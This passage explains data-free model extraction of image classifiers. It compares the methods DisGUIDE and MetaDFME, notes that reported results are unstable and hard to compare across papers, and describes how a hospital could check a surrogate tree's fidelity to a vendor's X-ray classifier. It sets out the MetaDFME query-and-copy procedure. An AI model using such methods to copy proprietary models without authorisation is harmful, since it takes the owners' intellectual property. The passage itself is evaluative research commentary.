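A substitute's performance can also change sharply during training. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 copy made with DisGUIDE, the earlier method that rewards disagreement between two substitutes, had an accuracy of 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million. Without real test images, someone with only generated ones would have no reliable way to tell that the later version was better.

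Agreement on the latest generated images is a poor guide to how well the substitute matches the model, because the generator keeps changing. If agreement falls, the substitute may have become worse, or the generator may have found harder images. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the swings in agreement to these changes in the generated data, which force the substitute to learn from a different distribution in every round.

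The drop to 51.43% seems to have been exceptional. In the paper's main results, DisGUIDE's average accuracy was 73.40% in the third quarter of the query budget, which includes the 7.4-million mark, and 80.94% in the last quarter. Both quoted figures are therefore below average for their stage. A user who stopped at a random point would probably get better than 51% accuracy, but couldn't rule out having stopped during a drop.

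Their remedy, MetaDFME, uses *meta-learning*, which trains a model so that it can adapt to a new task in a few steps. Each round of copying counts as a new task because the substitutes have changed. A round works like this:

1. The program makes a temporary copy of the generator and adjusts it for two steps, rewarding images on which the two substitutes disagree and an even mix of classes.
2. It moves the original generator part of the way towards the adjusted one.
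3. The adjusted generator produces images, and the target returns a hard label for each.
4. The substitutes learn from these images and from stored images, and the program discards the adjusted generator.

If $\theta$ is the list of the original generator's weights and $\hat\theta$ the adjusted list, step 2 is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon(\hat\theta-\theta)$$

where $\epsilon$ controls how far the generator moves. Every round starts from the same slowly changing generator, which should keep features that are useful in many rounds. Nguyen and colleagues call these features "meta-representations" but acknowledge that they don't know exactly what they are, or whether every dataset has them.

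The table gives the copies' accuracy when the query budget ran out. Both methods used the same budgets and only hard labels.

| Target | Target accuracy | DisGUIDE | MetaDFME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.1% | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| House numbers | 96.5% | 95.4% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | 81.8% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.3% | 50.2% | 56.4% |

MetaDFME's results also varied less after the first quarter. In the third quarter on CIFAR-10, it averaged 81.52%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.25 points, compared with ±0.80 for DisGUIDE. These intervals describe the average over the quarter, so they understate the risk of stopping at a bad moment. The researchers tested the copy about 50 times per quarter, so the intervals suggest that single results typically varied by about 1 point for MetaDFME and 3 for DisGUIDE.

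It is less clear that meta-learning is responsible. If the program adjusts the temporary generator for only one step, the update reduces to ordinary gradient descent with a smaller step size. That version reached 81.0%, slightly below DisGUIDE. Two steps gave 85.2% and five gave 83.2%. This is consistent with a second step helping, but the paper gives only one figure for each setting, so some of the difference may be random.

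MetaDFME's evaluation still depends on real data. The researchers measured accuracy on the target's held-out test set every 200 rounds and used it to compare runs with different numbers of adjustment steps. They did not report fidelity. With this method, it matters less when training stops, but users without real images can't check whether their own run was stable or whether its accuracy settled at 85% or 50%.

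The hospital is in a better position because it has X-rays of its own patients, and measuring fidelity doesn't require diagnoses. It could send 100 of these X-rays to the vendor's classifier once, store the predictions, and compare every version of the substitute with them. With 100 images, the standard error of the measured fidelity is at most 5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 51% from 74%. The highest score will be partly due to luck, so the staff should measure the chosen version's final fidelity on X-rays from different patients.

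### Why results from different papers are hard to compare

MetaDFME beats DisGUIDE when Nguyen's group runs DisGUIDE, but DisGUIDE's published hard-label results in the earlier comparison table, 87.9% on CIFAR-10 and 58.7% on CIFAR-100, are both higher than MetaDFME's. The group says DisGUIDE's experiments scaled the target's data to match the range of the generator's output. It left out this step in its own runs because a user wouldn't normally know the target's input range.

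The results for Truong's method on CIFAR-10 vary even more:

| Who ran it | Target accuracy | Queries | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | 95.5% | 20 million | 88.1% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 95.6% | 30 million | 59.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues, 18-layer target | 95.0% | 20 million | 40.6% |
| Zhu and colleagues, 34-layer target | 95.9% | 20 million | 31.2% |

The last two rows come from Zhu, Hu and colleagues' *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024). Their own method reached about 94% with 100,000 queries. They call it data-free, but it queries the target with real ImageNet photographs, which it selects by comparing their class names with the target's. Much of its advantage may come from these photographs.

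Such comparisons are difficult because papers test extraction under different conditions. The 2025 review by Oliynyk's group sorted its 47 papers on image classifiers by four sources of query data, three types of output, and whether the copy had the same architecture as the target, which gives 24 combinations. The reviewers argue that only papers with the same combination are comparable. No combination has more than 11 papers, and a quarter have none.

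The papers also leave out important information. None of the three common measures (accuracy, fidelity and transferability) appears in all 47, and many papers omit fidelity. *Transferability*, which Beetham's group used to compare boundaries, is how often a small image change that fools the copy also fools the target. In 12 papers that measured it, the reviewers found maximum changes ranging from 0.01 to 0.9. Larger changes fool models more easily, so the scores aren't comparable. Only 18 of the 47 papers state whether the copy started from pre-trained weights, and only 7 do so for the target.

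Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that researchers:

- state what data, outputs and pre-trained models the method uses, and count any queries used to label a validation set;
- compare a new method with earlier ones that had the same access and data;
- report accuracy and fidelity, together with the target's accuracy, on an unmodified standard test set;
- relate the number of queries to the difficulty of the task or the size of the model;
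- test each part of a method separately, publish negative results, and release enough detail for others to repeat the work.

These recommendations would prevent many unfair comparisons, but matching the conditions isn't enough. Truong's and Nguyen's groups used the same method, benchmark and network architectures, yet their results differ by 29 points. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that use explanations, declines to rank extraction methods across papers. It recommends plotting fidelity against the number of queries, which would also show the swings that can't be seen in a single final figure.

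### Checking a surrogate used for explanation

The hospital needs the surrogate to explain the vendor's classifier, so the surrogate's fidelity to the classifier matters more than its accuracy. The relevant inputs for measuring fidelity are those the explanation is supposed to cover, usually the hospital's own patients. Fidelity on the generated records can show whether the tree learned its training data, but the staff should report that figure separately.

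Fidelity scores also need a baseline. If the classifier labels 90% of patients "normal", a tree that always predicts "normal" has a fidelity of 90% but explains nothing. Reporting fidelity separately for patients the classifier labels "normal" and "pneumonia" would reveal the problem, because the tree would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second.

High overall fidelity can also hide a branch that is usually wrong. Suppose 4% of patients reach one leaf of a tree, and the tree matches the classifier on only 25% of them but on 98% of everyone else. Its overall fidelity is still 95%. *SoK* notes a related problem when the target is itself a tree, because test data may never reach some of its branches. If the vendor's model has a special rule for children and the test set contains none, the surrogate can omit the rule and still score 100%.

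The remedy is to collect or generate extra cases for each important leaf and group. If the surrogate agrees with the target on all of 300 randomly chosen children, the staff can be 95% confident that the two disagree on at most about 1% of children from the same population, but only if the staff did not use those 300 to build the tree.

Even copies with perfect fidelity can give different explanations, as the two trees for conditions A and B showed. The 2026 study of model multiplicity leaves open how much the explanations of high-fidelity copies agree. The hospital could investigate this for its own classifier by building perhaps 20 surrogates, each with a different random start and different generated records, and counting how often each rule appears. If only 3 of 20 equally faithful trees contain a rule about age, the staff should test that rule on the vendor's classifier by changing the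 age in real patients' records.
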